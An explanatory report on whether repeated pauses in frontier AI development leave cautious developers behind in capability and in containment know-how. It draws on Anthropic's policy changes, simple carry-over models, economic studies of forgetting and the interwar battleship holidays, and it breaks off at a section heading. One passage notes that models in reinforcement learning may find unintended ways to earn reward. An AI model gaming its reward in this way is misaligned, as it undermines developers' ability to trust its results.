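# Do repeated pauses in AI development leave cautious developers further behind?

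## The question and the two claims in dispute

A pause in AI development is a period in which a developer stops or delays some part of building or using new AI systems, usually because it doubts that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, each paused more than once in 2026. Both are frontier developers, meaning that they are among the few that build the most capable systems, and both have rivals that can keep working during a pause. A company that pauses while others continue may fall behind them, and one that pauses repeatedly may end up too far behind to matter. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the answer may be different for how capable a developer's models are than for how well it can control them.

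### How developers make a frontier model, and where a pause can fall

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Over weeks or months, on many thousands of chips, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Every later stage builds on the result, so a pause here delays the whole next generation, though the developer keeps the models it already has. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that when Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, the models it was already selling stayed available.

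The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Models learn much of their skill at long, multi-step tasks during RL. They can also learn bad habits, because a model may find ways to earn the reward that its developer never intended. A developer that pauses RL still has a pretrained model, but that model stops improving at tasks.

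Testing runs alongside training and continues after it. Staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and try to break the safeguards, sometimes by giving the model tools and a simulated computer network. A pause in testing removes the risk of an accident during a test, but it also means developers learn less about the model.

Developers usually use a new model internally before releasing it. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. A developer that keeps a new model from its own engineers therefore gives up a tool for building the next one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a short version of this restriction that Anthropic has adopted. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on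 making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt.

Release is the last stage a developer can pause. It can withhold a finished model from the public and keep using it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it gave to about 40 organisations, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The developer loses sales and user feedback, but work on successors can continue at full speed. A reader therefore learns little from the phrase "a six-week pause" without knowing which activity stopped.

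### The capability claim and the know-how claim

The capability claim is that repeated pauses leave cautious developers ever further behind in what their models can do. Few people would deny that a pause delays a developer, but the claim also requires that some of the resulting gap remain when the next pause begins. If the developer catches up in between, the tenth pause does no more harm than the first. The dispute is about how much of the gap remains (the carry-over factor). Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing, quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This is weak evidence, because companies list in such filings whatever might go wrong.

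The know-how claim concerns containment, the technical and organisational measures that keep a system within the limits its developer has set. Examples are sealed test environments, monitoring of how a model uses its tools, and shutdown procedures. On this view, people learn to build and run these measures by working with frontier systems, because weaker models do not find the same flaws in them. A developer that stepped back from the frontier would be practising on outdated problems, and might also lose the know-how it had as staff left and unused routines lapsed.

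One of these claims can be true while the other is false. Rojas reported that during the delay to pretraining, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects that included alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend). In those weeks the company was probably slower on capability and was certainly putting more labour into safety. The headcount measures only effort, so it does not show whether that labour produced any containment know-how. A developer could also lead in capability while being bad at containment.

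But the two are linked. If know-how depends on frontier models and rivals do not share theirs, a developer that falls behind in capability will later fall behind in know-how.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. The company committed to stop development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this history and reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. People disagree about how firm Anthropic's commitment was. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that an earlier text on such commitments did not explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but finds it odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where rivals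 keep going.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, ended the unconditional promise and gives a collective action problem as the reason. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build safeguards while others continue without strong ones, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful ones "lose their ability to do safety research". This argument contains both claims, that careful developers lose their position and that they lose know-how as a result. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the argument is a forecast. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's blunter remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

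Anthropic's (2026) explanation, in the post that announced version 3.0, also includes problems unrelated to falling behind a rival. The company says its capability thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not establish that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory trials were not finished until after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels alone.

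The same post contains some evidence against the know-how claim. Anthropic writes that the old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and that it introduced the full set of safeguards for that level in May 2025 at reasonable cost. A rule that threatened a pause apparently made the company better at safety. This evidence is limited, because classifiers mainly stop people from misusing a model, which is different from containing a model that acts on its own. It also concerns only the threat of a pause, so it cannot show what happens to know-how during one.

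A conditional form of the pledge remains in an appendix on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It does not promise to delay if a competitor is close and lacks such measures. Anthropic kept an appendix of this kind when it revised the policy in July 2026.

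In effect, the company is willing to give up a lead for the sake of caution but not to fall behind. A developer that kept strictly to such a rule could lose its lead repeatedly, but it would stop pausing alone at about the point where the capability claim begins to apply.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

A developer can pause alone (a unilateral pause) or together with its main rivals (a coordinated pause). In their June essay *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark write that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. A useful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and a way for them to check on each other. It would also need agreed terms for starting and ending, and someone to rule on disputes. Training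 runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Critics have doubted both Anthropic's motive and the practicality of an agreed pause. Fudan University points out that Anthropic filed a confidential draft prospectus three days before publishing the essay and released two new models five days after it. It also quotes an analyst, Holger Mueller, who wondered whether the company wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead. Anthropic plainly has commercial reasons to believe that pausing alone is futile, but that does not refute its argument. The practical objection is that the models might pass through several generations before anyone signed an agreement. This seems to me a stronger objection than the one about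 motive only if negotiations are expected to be slow.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). By late October, the company had chosen to delay its own pretraining without waiting for rivals, according to a stock-market filing quoted by Tech Trenches. But he treats the size of the risk as something developers can change by how they build, and he still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

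Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes that phrase and disagrees with it. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a hard push for an international deal. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

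The reply to the capability claim behind proposals of this kind is that if every leading developer stops for the same six months, none gains on the others. But a developer that stays outside the agreement, or cheats, gains just as it would from a rival's unilateral pause. Zvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set an example of good practice from second place, so a developer that loses the lead need not lose all its influence.

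### Does safety research need the newest models?

Coordination does much less to answer the know-how claim. If people learn containment by handling frontier systems, a pause that everyone keeps could slow that learning everywhere. The best-known version of this worry predates the 2026 pauses. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued against a government moratorium when GPT-4 was the strongest model available. She wrote that alignment researchers need a feedback loop in which they observe how a system behaves, choose a correction and see whether it works. A moratorium would leave them testing ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

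Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had nothing like a general-purpose system to study, so they worked on theory and toy experiments, and she judges that most of the results did little to help align powerful AI. A long freeze, or a ban on internal use that also covered safety work, would resemble that period much more closely than a delay to the next training run, which leaves a developer with its current models. A reader commenting on *AI pause will likely backfire* notes that several people had already questioned whether alignment research needs larger models.

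An experiment from 2026 gives Belrose's side newer support. Anthropic had a group of Claude-powered agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. If strong models do safety research this well, a developer without them loses research labour as well as a subject to study. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people still chose the problem and the scoring. The experiment also tested alignment research, which is only indirectly relevant to containment.

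Belrose also raised an objection that applies even if every developer pauses. Chips would keep improving while software development was paused. She cites a rate at which performance for a given price doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years, and developers could use all of that speed as soon as the pause ended. Capabilities might then jump just when safety researchers were out of practice. The same rate gives a gain of about 3% over a six-week pause, so this objection is about long pauses.

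### Two tests for every case

Anthropic's policy, its June essay and Belrose's essay all treat a pause as a single event. None of them works out what a second or third pause would add to the first, though both claims depend on the answer. Past restrictions can provide some evidence, and this report applies the same two tests to each case.

One test is to measure the gap between the restrained developer and its leading rival, in time or in points on a stated index, at the start of a restriction, at its end, and at the start of the next one. A gap that opens during a restriction shows only that the developer lost ground by stopping. The capability claim gains support if the gap is still there when the next restriction begins, and more support if it has grown. Money, chips and talent also affect the gap, so a developer may fall behind after a pause for unrelated reasons. The kind of rivalry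 matters too, since a gap that closed between university laboratories might not close between companies. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, from Homeland Security News Wire, contrasts scientific rivals, who may be able to restrain themselves, with commercial rivals, who rarely do.

The other test is whether the restrained developer kept or gained safety know-how. This covers whether it kept its experienced staff and test facilities, and whether it could do anything at the end of the pause that it could not do before. Working safeguards and a record of handling accidents count for more than budgets or promises. Where the sources allow, the developer is compared with rivals that carried on, because it can learn a good deal during a pause and still learn less than it would have by continuing.

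## How a gap can fade, add up or grow over repeated pauses

A developer that loses six weeks to each pause may end up twelve weeks behind its rivals, or years behind. A small model, made for this reference with invented numbers, shows how both can happen.

Suppose each pause costs a developer d weeks, and a share λ of the old gap (the carry-over factor) survives until the next pause. Then:

new gap = λ × old gap + d

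With d at six weeks and a developer that starts level with its rival, the gap in weeks after each pause is:

| Pause | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 13.2 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 18 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 24 | 32.2 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 30 | 44.6 |

In this example, each pause sets a developer back six weeks (d), and the gap is multiplied by λ before the next pause. At λ = 0.5, the gap never exceeds 12 weeks, because a developer 12 weeks behind would regain six weeks before the next pause and then lose six again. For any λ below 1, the limit is d/(1 − λ). At λ = 1, the developer regains nothing between pauses, so each pause adds a full six weeks to the gap. At λ = 1.2, the gap grows by a fifth between pauses, and after ten pauses the developer is about 156 weeks behind, although it stopped work for only 60.

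The columns differ little at first. After two pauses, the gap ranges from 9 to 13.2 weeks across them, so estimating λ from two or three pauses in a single year requires measuring the gap to within a week or two.

λ also depends on how often a developer pauses. If half of any gap closes every six months, a developer that pauses twice a year has a λ of 0.5. One that pauses every three months has a λ of about 0.71 and a ceiling of about 20 weeks, and one that pauses once a year has a λ of 0.25 and a ceiling of 8.

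The same rule applies to leads. At λ = 0.5, a developer that is 20 weeks ahead when its first pause begins falls behind during its third, because leads fade as fast as lags do. At λ = 1.2, the same developer stays ahead until its fifth pause, and if it had started more than 36 weeks ahead, its lead would grow despite the pauses. A leader that pauses therefore loses its lead soonest when gaps fade, but in that case it never falls far behind.

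### Why a gap might close

Developers keep growing, and this alone could bring λ below 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of how fast the inputs to AI research grow in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Each year, the total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3, and the staff of frontier developers by a factor of two to three. They assume that research effort as a whole triples each year.

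Their paper is not about pauses, but the figure can be applied to them. A pause leaves a developer behind by a fixed amount of research. If its capacity triples in a year, research that would take six weeks now will take only two weeks then. That gives a λ of about 0.33 for yearly pauses and 0.58 for half-yearly ones, with a ceiling of roughly 14 weeks on the total gap in the second case. This assumes that the developer keeps hiring and adding chips at its rivals' pace during the pause.

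Delaying a training run doesn't have to stop most research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. A developer that delays a final run can therefore keep experimenting and accumulating ideas for it. If the pause also covers experiments, most of the research stops and the chips sit idle, and that computing time can't be recovered.

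Ideas from outside also accumulate. Cunningham and colleagues use one estimate that, each year, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third of what it was. At that rate, a training run that starts six weeks late would need about 12% less computing power for the same result, provided the developer learns what its rivals found in the meantime. It may learn this from publications or new hires. It may also imitate a released product, which is cheaper than inventing one because the developer already knows that the approach works.

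A latecomer can gain only so much this way. Another estimate in the same paper puts algorithmic progress at 2.5 times a year for frontier-scale pretraining and only 1.5 times at small scale. Many ideas apparently help only in very large training runs, so a developer whose computing power has fallen behind could read about all of them and still gain less.

The leader may also find progress harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a term, "frontier hardness", for how further improvement becomes less productive as capability advances. If hardness rises steeply, the leader slows down while the follower still has easier gains to make.

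### What shipyards and aircraft plants forgot

Researchers have measured forgetting for longer than any other force that could raise λ. Economists had long known that the cost of making a product falls as a factory makes more of it, which they call learning by doing. They usually measured a factory's experience by its total past output, which assumes that no experience is lost.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, tested that assumption using production data from American shipyards of the Second World War. They modelled a yard's experience as a stock that grew with each month's output and lost a fixed share every month, and they estimated that share. Experience faded quickly, so a simple count of past ships greatly overstated how much of it remained. The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a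 summary that puts the estimated loss at 15% to 25% a month.

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) applied the same formula to the Lockheed L-1011 airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied between 4 and 42 a year, and Benkard had the direct labour hours for each one. Hours fell as the learning curve predicts until the 112th aircraft, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of the first. They then rose, reaching a second peak in 1980, when output was high again. A standard learning curve cannot produce this rise. Letting experience fade added only one parameter to the model and cut its squared error from 12.9 to 2.9. In the fuller version of the model, about 4% of experience disappeared each month, leaving 61% after a year.

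Later work has weakened both results. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study in which Morris Kleiner and two co-authors looked at costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and its competitor McDonnell Douglas. Supervisors and managers had kept the production lines going during the strikes, and costs rose only slightly before returning to normal. When Kleiner and his co-authors added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to a model of production, forgetting explained much less of the L-1011's rising costs. Benkard had considered strikes and shortages as explanations and rejected them. Kleiner's team had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure, so their study does not settle the matter either.

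The shipyard result has held up less well. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) used wartime records to show that output per worker at one large yard rose along with investment in equipment, while quality fell and more ships developed fractures that endangered their crews. Some of the apparent learning was therefore not learning. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used better data from the National Archives and found that forgetting was far slower than earlier studies had reported, and possibly zero. The summary that kingcnut quotes gives 3% to 6% a month for this re-estimate, which is less cautious than Thompson's wording.

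| Estimate | Loss per month | Left after six weeks | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyards, 1990 | 15–25% | 67–80% | 3–14% |
| Shipyards, re-estimate as quoted | 3–6% | 92–96% | 48–69% |
| L-1011 | 4% | 95% | 61% |

The lower rates seem more credible to me because they rest on better data. At those rates, an organisation loses less than a tenth of its experience in a six-week stop, even if nobody practises, and most of it in a stop of several years. These figures are for manual production, and nobody has measured the equivalent for teams that train AI models.

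Forgetting alone does not push λ above 1. In the formula that Argote and colleagues introduced, a rival that keeps working forgets at the same rate as everyone else, but its work replaces what it loses. Any difference in experience therefore shrinks at that rate too, and on Benkard's estimate 61% of it would remain after a year. λ rises if the developer also works more slowly after the pause than before it. Benkard describes how this can happen in aircraft plants, where companies lay workers off in a slump, often cannot get them back, and have to train new ones. A seniority rule made things worse, because filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs. A developer that keeps its engineers on other projects, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining, is more like the plants that managers kept open during a strike than the plants that laid people off.

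Lost revenue can also make the gap grow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in money, which pays for the chips and data needed to improve the models further. They think this is already happening within individual companies. A developer that falls behind during a pause may sell less and buy fewer chips while its rival buys more, in which case the gap grows after the pause ends. However, AI developers still fund most of their spending with outside investment, so a few weeks of weak sales probably matter less than whether investors think the company will recover.

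Fear of losing experience can also change behaviour before any pause. In *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues model competing firms that both learn and forget, and find that this combination can lead to aggressive pricing. One plausible reason is that a firm that loses experience when idle has more to gain from every sale. A developer in that position would be reluctant to pause.

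### When a small lead settles a race

The carry-over model leaves out how rivals respond to a gap. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, asked when a head start is enough to end a contest. In their basic model, two firms compete for a patent, and a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the total time it has spent on research. The research would be profitable for one firm alone, but not for two that both continue to the end.

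Under these conditions, the firm that started earlier stays and the other drops out at once, however small the head start, even if the follower's chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. After that it would never quit, and the follower would face a loss. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend money on staying in until then.

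In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, firms accumulate experience at the same speed while they work, so a lag stays constant and λ is exactly 1. They assume that a firm that stops research is out of the race for good. They add that this assumption might seem unnecessary, since a firm that stops for a while can only lose ground. A leader with a five-week head start that paused for six weeks would put its rival in the winning position.

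The result changes if the follower can jump ahead. In a second version, the firms must make a preliminary invention before working on the final one. Luck then matters at each stage, and a follower that makes the preliminary invention first becomes more likely to win. Followers can also leapfrog when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower can catch up before the leader reacts. As the delay shrinks to zero, the tiny head start again decides who wins. Between these extremes, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the others give up once one is far enough ahead.

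AI development looks more like the versions with leapfrogging. It has several stages, each new generation of models gives a follower another chance, and developers keep much of their work secret. The first developer to finish also doesn't take the whole market, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have paying customers. One six-week pause is therefore unlikely to drive a developer out. But the intermediate result suggests that investors or the developer itself might give up if the gap became large enough, and at λ = 1 or above, enough pauses would make it that large.

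Rivals may also become less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build the first transformative AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. It also grows when teams know more about each other, which is a concern for coordinated pauses because they require developers to check on one another. But the model includes no agreement to pause, so its warning applies to races in which teams know about each other's progress and none has promised to stop.

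### Models that speed up their makers' research

The most serious argument for a λ above 1 is newer than any of these models. If a developer's best model helps to build the next one, a developer with better models should also improve faster. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback must be before progress accelerates without any growth in chips or staff. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

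return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number. The last quantity is about 6.5, based on data on how the index rises with computing power. For the loop to sustain itself, the middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must make its developer's research at least 15% more productive.

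Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would lower the estimate to about 4%. On these numbers the loop is too weak to sustain itself, although the researchers believe it is getting stronger.

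The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Their paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Using that figure alone would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. The threshold could also be higher than calculated if research effort is growing much faster than threefold, because the return to research would then be lower. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), the research organisation where they work, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

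Even a self-sustaining loop would not necessarily lengthen a lag measured in weeks. A developer that resumes after a six-week pause can follow its rival's path six weeks later, with the same help from its own models. But as progress accelerates, those six weeks would represent a growing difference in capability. If the frontier advances by 12 index points a year, a developer six weeks behind is about 1.4 points behind. If progress doubles in speed, the same lag becomes 2.8 points, and if progress slows, the gap in points shrinks. λ can therefore exceed 1 when measured in points while the lag in weeks stays constant. This fits a warning by Cunningham and colleagues that, under acceleration, small differences in skill between developers could turn into large differences in power. For the lag in weeks to grow as well, the leader would have to take something from the follower, such as customers,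 chips or staff.

The loop also raises d, the progress lost in each pause. If a developer bars its researchers from using a new model for six weeks, and the model would have doubled their speed, they lose the equivalent of three weeks of progress at the faster speed. If it would have quadrupled their speed, they lose four and a half. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) suggests how quickly researchers can come to rely on coding agents, models that write and run code by themselves. The median researcher's daily spending on them rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the sharp rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending is a poor measure of output, but a ban on internal use in August would clearly have disrupted more work than one in February.

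Bottlenecks could limit how far a gap compounds. AI may speed up only some parts of research, and those parts may have limited room to improve. Software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can improve only twofold. Once the leader has used up the easy gains, it has to wait for progress on the parts that AI does not help with, and the follower can catch up by making the same gains later. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary speed-up a growth spurt. A gap that opened during one might seem to compound for a few months and then close.

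### Know-how grows with effort and exposure

Containment know-how needs a separate model, because a pause can increase one of the things that produce it. The illustration below is again this reference's own. Suppose know-how fades by 5% every six weeks, close to Benkard's rate for aircraft, and grows by the effort put into safety multiplied by exposure to frontier systems:

new know-how = 0.95 × old know-how + effort × exposure

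A developer starts with 100 units. Over a normal six weeks, it puts in 10 units of effort at full exposure (1.0) and ends with 105.

Now suppose the developer delays pretraining its next model and moves staff to safety work, which doubles effort to 20. It can still study its newest existing model, so exposure falls only to 0.8. Know-how rises to 95 + 16 = 111, six more than without the pause.

Suppose instead that the pause also keeps safety staff away from the newest models. Effort doubles as before, but exposure falls to 0.2. Know-how drops to 95 + 4 = 99, which is less than the developer started with and six less than it would have had if it had not paused.

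A developer that pauses gains more know-how than a rival that never stops if its increase in effort outweighs its loss of exposure. If it doubles its effort, it must keep more than half of its exposure. At 0.4, it would end with know-how of 103, having learned something but less than the rival. Multiplying effort by exposure is a strong assumption, since it means that effort doesn't help without exposure. Belrose's account of alignment research before GPT-3 supports this assumption. If researchers can learn a good deal from theory or older models, the loss from pausing is smaller.

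The aircraft data suggest that practice on older AI models may partly substitute for practice on newer ones. Lockheed built a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage in the same plants as the longer version. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of production tasks overlapped between the two. If experience carries over only partly between close variants of one aircraft, containment skills learned on one generation of AI models may not fully apply to the next.

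In this model, gains and losses of know-how both fade over repeated pauses because everyone forgets. With a pause every six months, about 80% of any difference remains at the next one, so losses of six units per pause would build up to at most 30 units. That limit holds only if exposure returns to normal after each pause. A developer that has fallen behind in capability and has no access to its rivals' models would keep working at reduced exposure. With an exposure of 0.8 and ordinary effort, it would gain 8 units every six weeks while the leader gained 10. Even if it never paused again, its shortfall would keep growing until it caught up in capability or the shortfall reached 40 units.

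## The battleship building holidays, 1922 to 1936

Between the world wars, the main naval powers agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, which people at the time called a building holiday. Before the ten years were up, they agreed to extend it by five, which left no time to recover between the two pauses. Britain kept records of what its factories could make before, during and after the holiday. Because the powers paused together, the holiday is better evidence about lost capacity than about what a developer loses by stopping alone.

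### What the treaties allowed

In 1921 Britain had the largest navy in the world and heavy war debts, while the United States and Japan were building ships that Britain would struggle to match. Both the government and the Admiralty, which ran the navy, came to want limits, according to *Planning and Profits* (Miller, 2015), a thesis on the British naval arms industry. Five powers signed the Washington Treaty on 6 February 1922. It gave Britain and the United States equal tonnage in capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers), Japan 60% of that, and France and Italy about a third. New capital ships could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns with a bore of at most 16 inches.

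The treaty also barred its members from starting a capital ship before 12 November 1931. The copy at the National Library of New Zealand includes two exceptions. Britain could build two ships, later named Nelson and Rodney, because its rivals were keeping new ships with 16-inch guns and it had none. France and Italy could start some replacements early. The treaty limited cruisers, which are smaller warships, to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number.

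The London Treaty of 1930 extended the building holiday. In its first article, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five powers gave up their right to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. Japan walked out of the next round of talks in January 1936 and Italy refused to sign, so the second London Treaty covered only Britain, France and the United States. It let them build battleships again, but with guns no larger than 14 inches.

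### What British industry lost

Battleships need thick armour plate, heavy guns and revolving gun turrets, which merchant ships do not. According to Miller, British yards had nearly £12 million of naval orders in hand before the Washington talks and £721,000 six months after the signing.

The best figures for armour are in the second chapter of M. M. Postan's official history of British war production, online at ibiblio as *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*. At the end of 1918, five firms could make up to 60,000 tons a year. After the Washington Treaty, only three stayed in the business, and capacity fell to about 3,500 tons. Much of that 94% fall would have come with peace anyway, because the 1918 figure is a wartime peak.

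The Admiralty tried to slow the loss. In November 1926 a member of parliament pointed out that one of the country's five armour plants could supply all the cruisers the treaty permitted until 1931 (Hansard, 1926). The navy minister explained the following week that each maker was getting a share of the orders, at prices that covered the higher cost of small quantities (Hansard, 1926). Miller traces this arrangement to a secretive agreement of 1925. The Treasury protested once the government's auditor found out. The scheme collapsed after a payment of £60,000 in 1929, when the navy ordered no armour. For comparison, one of the battleships Britain began in 1937 cost about £7.5 million.

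Even fewer firms made guns and turrets. Miller writes that from 1925 Vickers was the only British company that could make turret mountings. The navy divided its small orders for gun forgings among Vickers, Armstrong Whitworth and Beardmore, but the first two then merged and Beardmore collapsed in 1930. Official papers from 1933 list the merged company as the only source of turrets and the only private arms firm still able to fill large orders of every kind.

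The 1930 extension therefore affected an industry that had little capacity left to lose. Postan judges that the remaining 3,500 tons of armour capacity was just enough for the ships Britain built between 1925 and 1931. The Admiralty then subsidised new plant for another 18,000 tons because it expected battleship building to resume. Vickers was also expanding by 1935. The extension delayed orders for these factories, but there is no sign that it repeated the damage of the first holiday, largely because the government began paying to rebuild capacity before the extension ended.

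### The bottlenecks of rearmament

That recovery came too late for the first rearmament programmes. Postan puts the navy's armour needs at about 22,000 tons in 1936 and 42,000 in 1939, and even the first 18,000 tons of new capacity was not fully available by the end of 1937. Britain bought more than 12,500 tons from Czechoslovakia, of which 10,000 had arrived when war broke out. Yet by the middle of 1938 British plants could have reached about 62,000 tons a year in wartime, slightly more than in 1918.

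Gun mountings took longer. The navy needed 5,325 tons of them in 1936, which filled the existing capacity, and expected to need over 11,000 tons by 1939. By early 1938 deliveries were at least three months late. Postan thinks the main cause was a shortage of skilled workers, though some people blamed new designs or the priority given to anti-aircraft guns. During the lean years Vickers had been unable to keep enough of its gunmakers, and armament firms had also lost much of their strength in design. The Admiralty eventually rescheduled its whole building programme around the supply of mountings. This eased the shortages of armour and heavy guns, because ships waiting for turrets did not need either yet.

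With funding, the armour plants were rebuilt within a few years, but the shortage of experienced people lasted longer. This fits the evidence on lost know-how at aircraft plants, where layoffs did more harm than pauses in which the staff stayed. Preserving a small core of firms helped only partly. The Admiralty had subsidised four makers of fire control gear, the instruments that aim a ship's guns, and by 1939 it had 28 makers with nine times the capacity of 1936. It still expected to receive only about 35% of the main anti-aircraft control equipment it needed for cruisers and battleships.

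### Treaties, budgets and the slump

The treaties were only one cause of the decline. By Miller's figures, the naval budget fell from £156.5 million in 1919/20 to £80.8 million in 1921/22, so most of the cuts came before the Washington Treaty could have had much effect. Spending dropped to £56.2 million the next year and then stayed between £52 million and £60 million until 1931. Because Britain's war debts were so large, the Treasury might well have cancelled some of the battlecruisers ordered in 1921 even if the talks had failed.

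The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so cruiser orders give an idea of how budgets affected shipbuilding. In 1924 the Admiralty calculated that it would need at least 46 new cruisers within ten years. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, thought war with Japan a remote prospect and opposed the plan. The Cabinet settled on seven cruisers over two years, and private yards got only three of the contracts. The yards could not live on merchant work either, because shipping lines already had young fleets. The price of a typical cargo ship fell from over £250,000 in 1920 to under £60,000 in 1926. Beardmore was losing significant sums by 1924, so its decline began before the Depression, which later made conditions worse for every yard.

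The effect of the treaties is clearest in armour and turrets. Even a generous cruiser programme would not have kept five armour plants busy, as the exchange in parliament showed. But most of Britain's capital ships had entered service between 1915 and 1917, and Miller doubts that the navy would have replaced them before the 1930s even without the treaties. If he is right, the Washington Treaty mainly deprived the industry of the ships already on order in 1921. The 1930 treaty then prevented replacements that might have started in 1931, though the Depression could have stopped them anyway.

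Budgets also slowed the recovery. Until late 1938 the government limited spending on naval rearmament and told the armed services not to disturb normal trade. Firms that could have made fire control gear were therefore busy with civilian work such as accounting machines. Miller argues that fairly small investments and stockpiles in the 1920s and 1930s would have eased the shortages of guns, armour and skilled labour. The low cost of the abandoned armour subsidy supports his argument, although a subsidy for idle plant would not have kept gunmakers in practice.

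### Whether Britain fell behind

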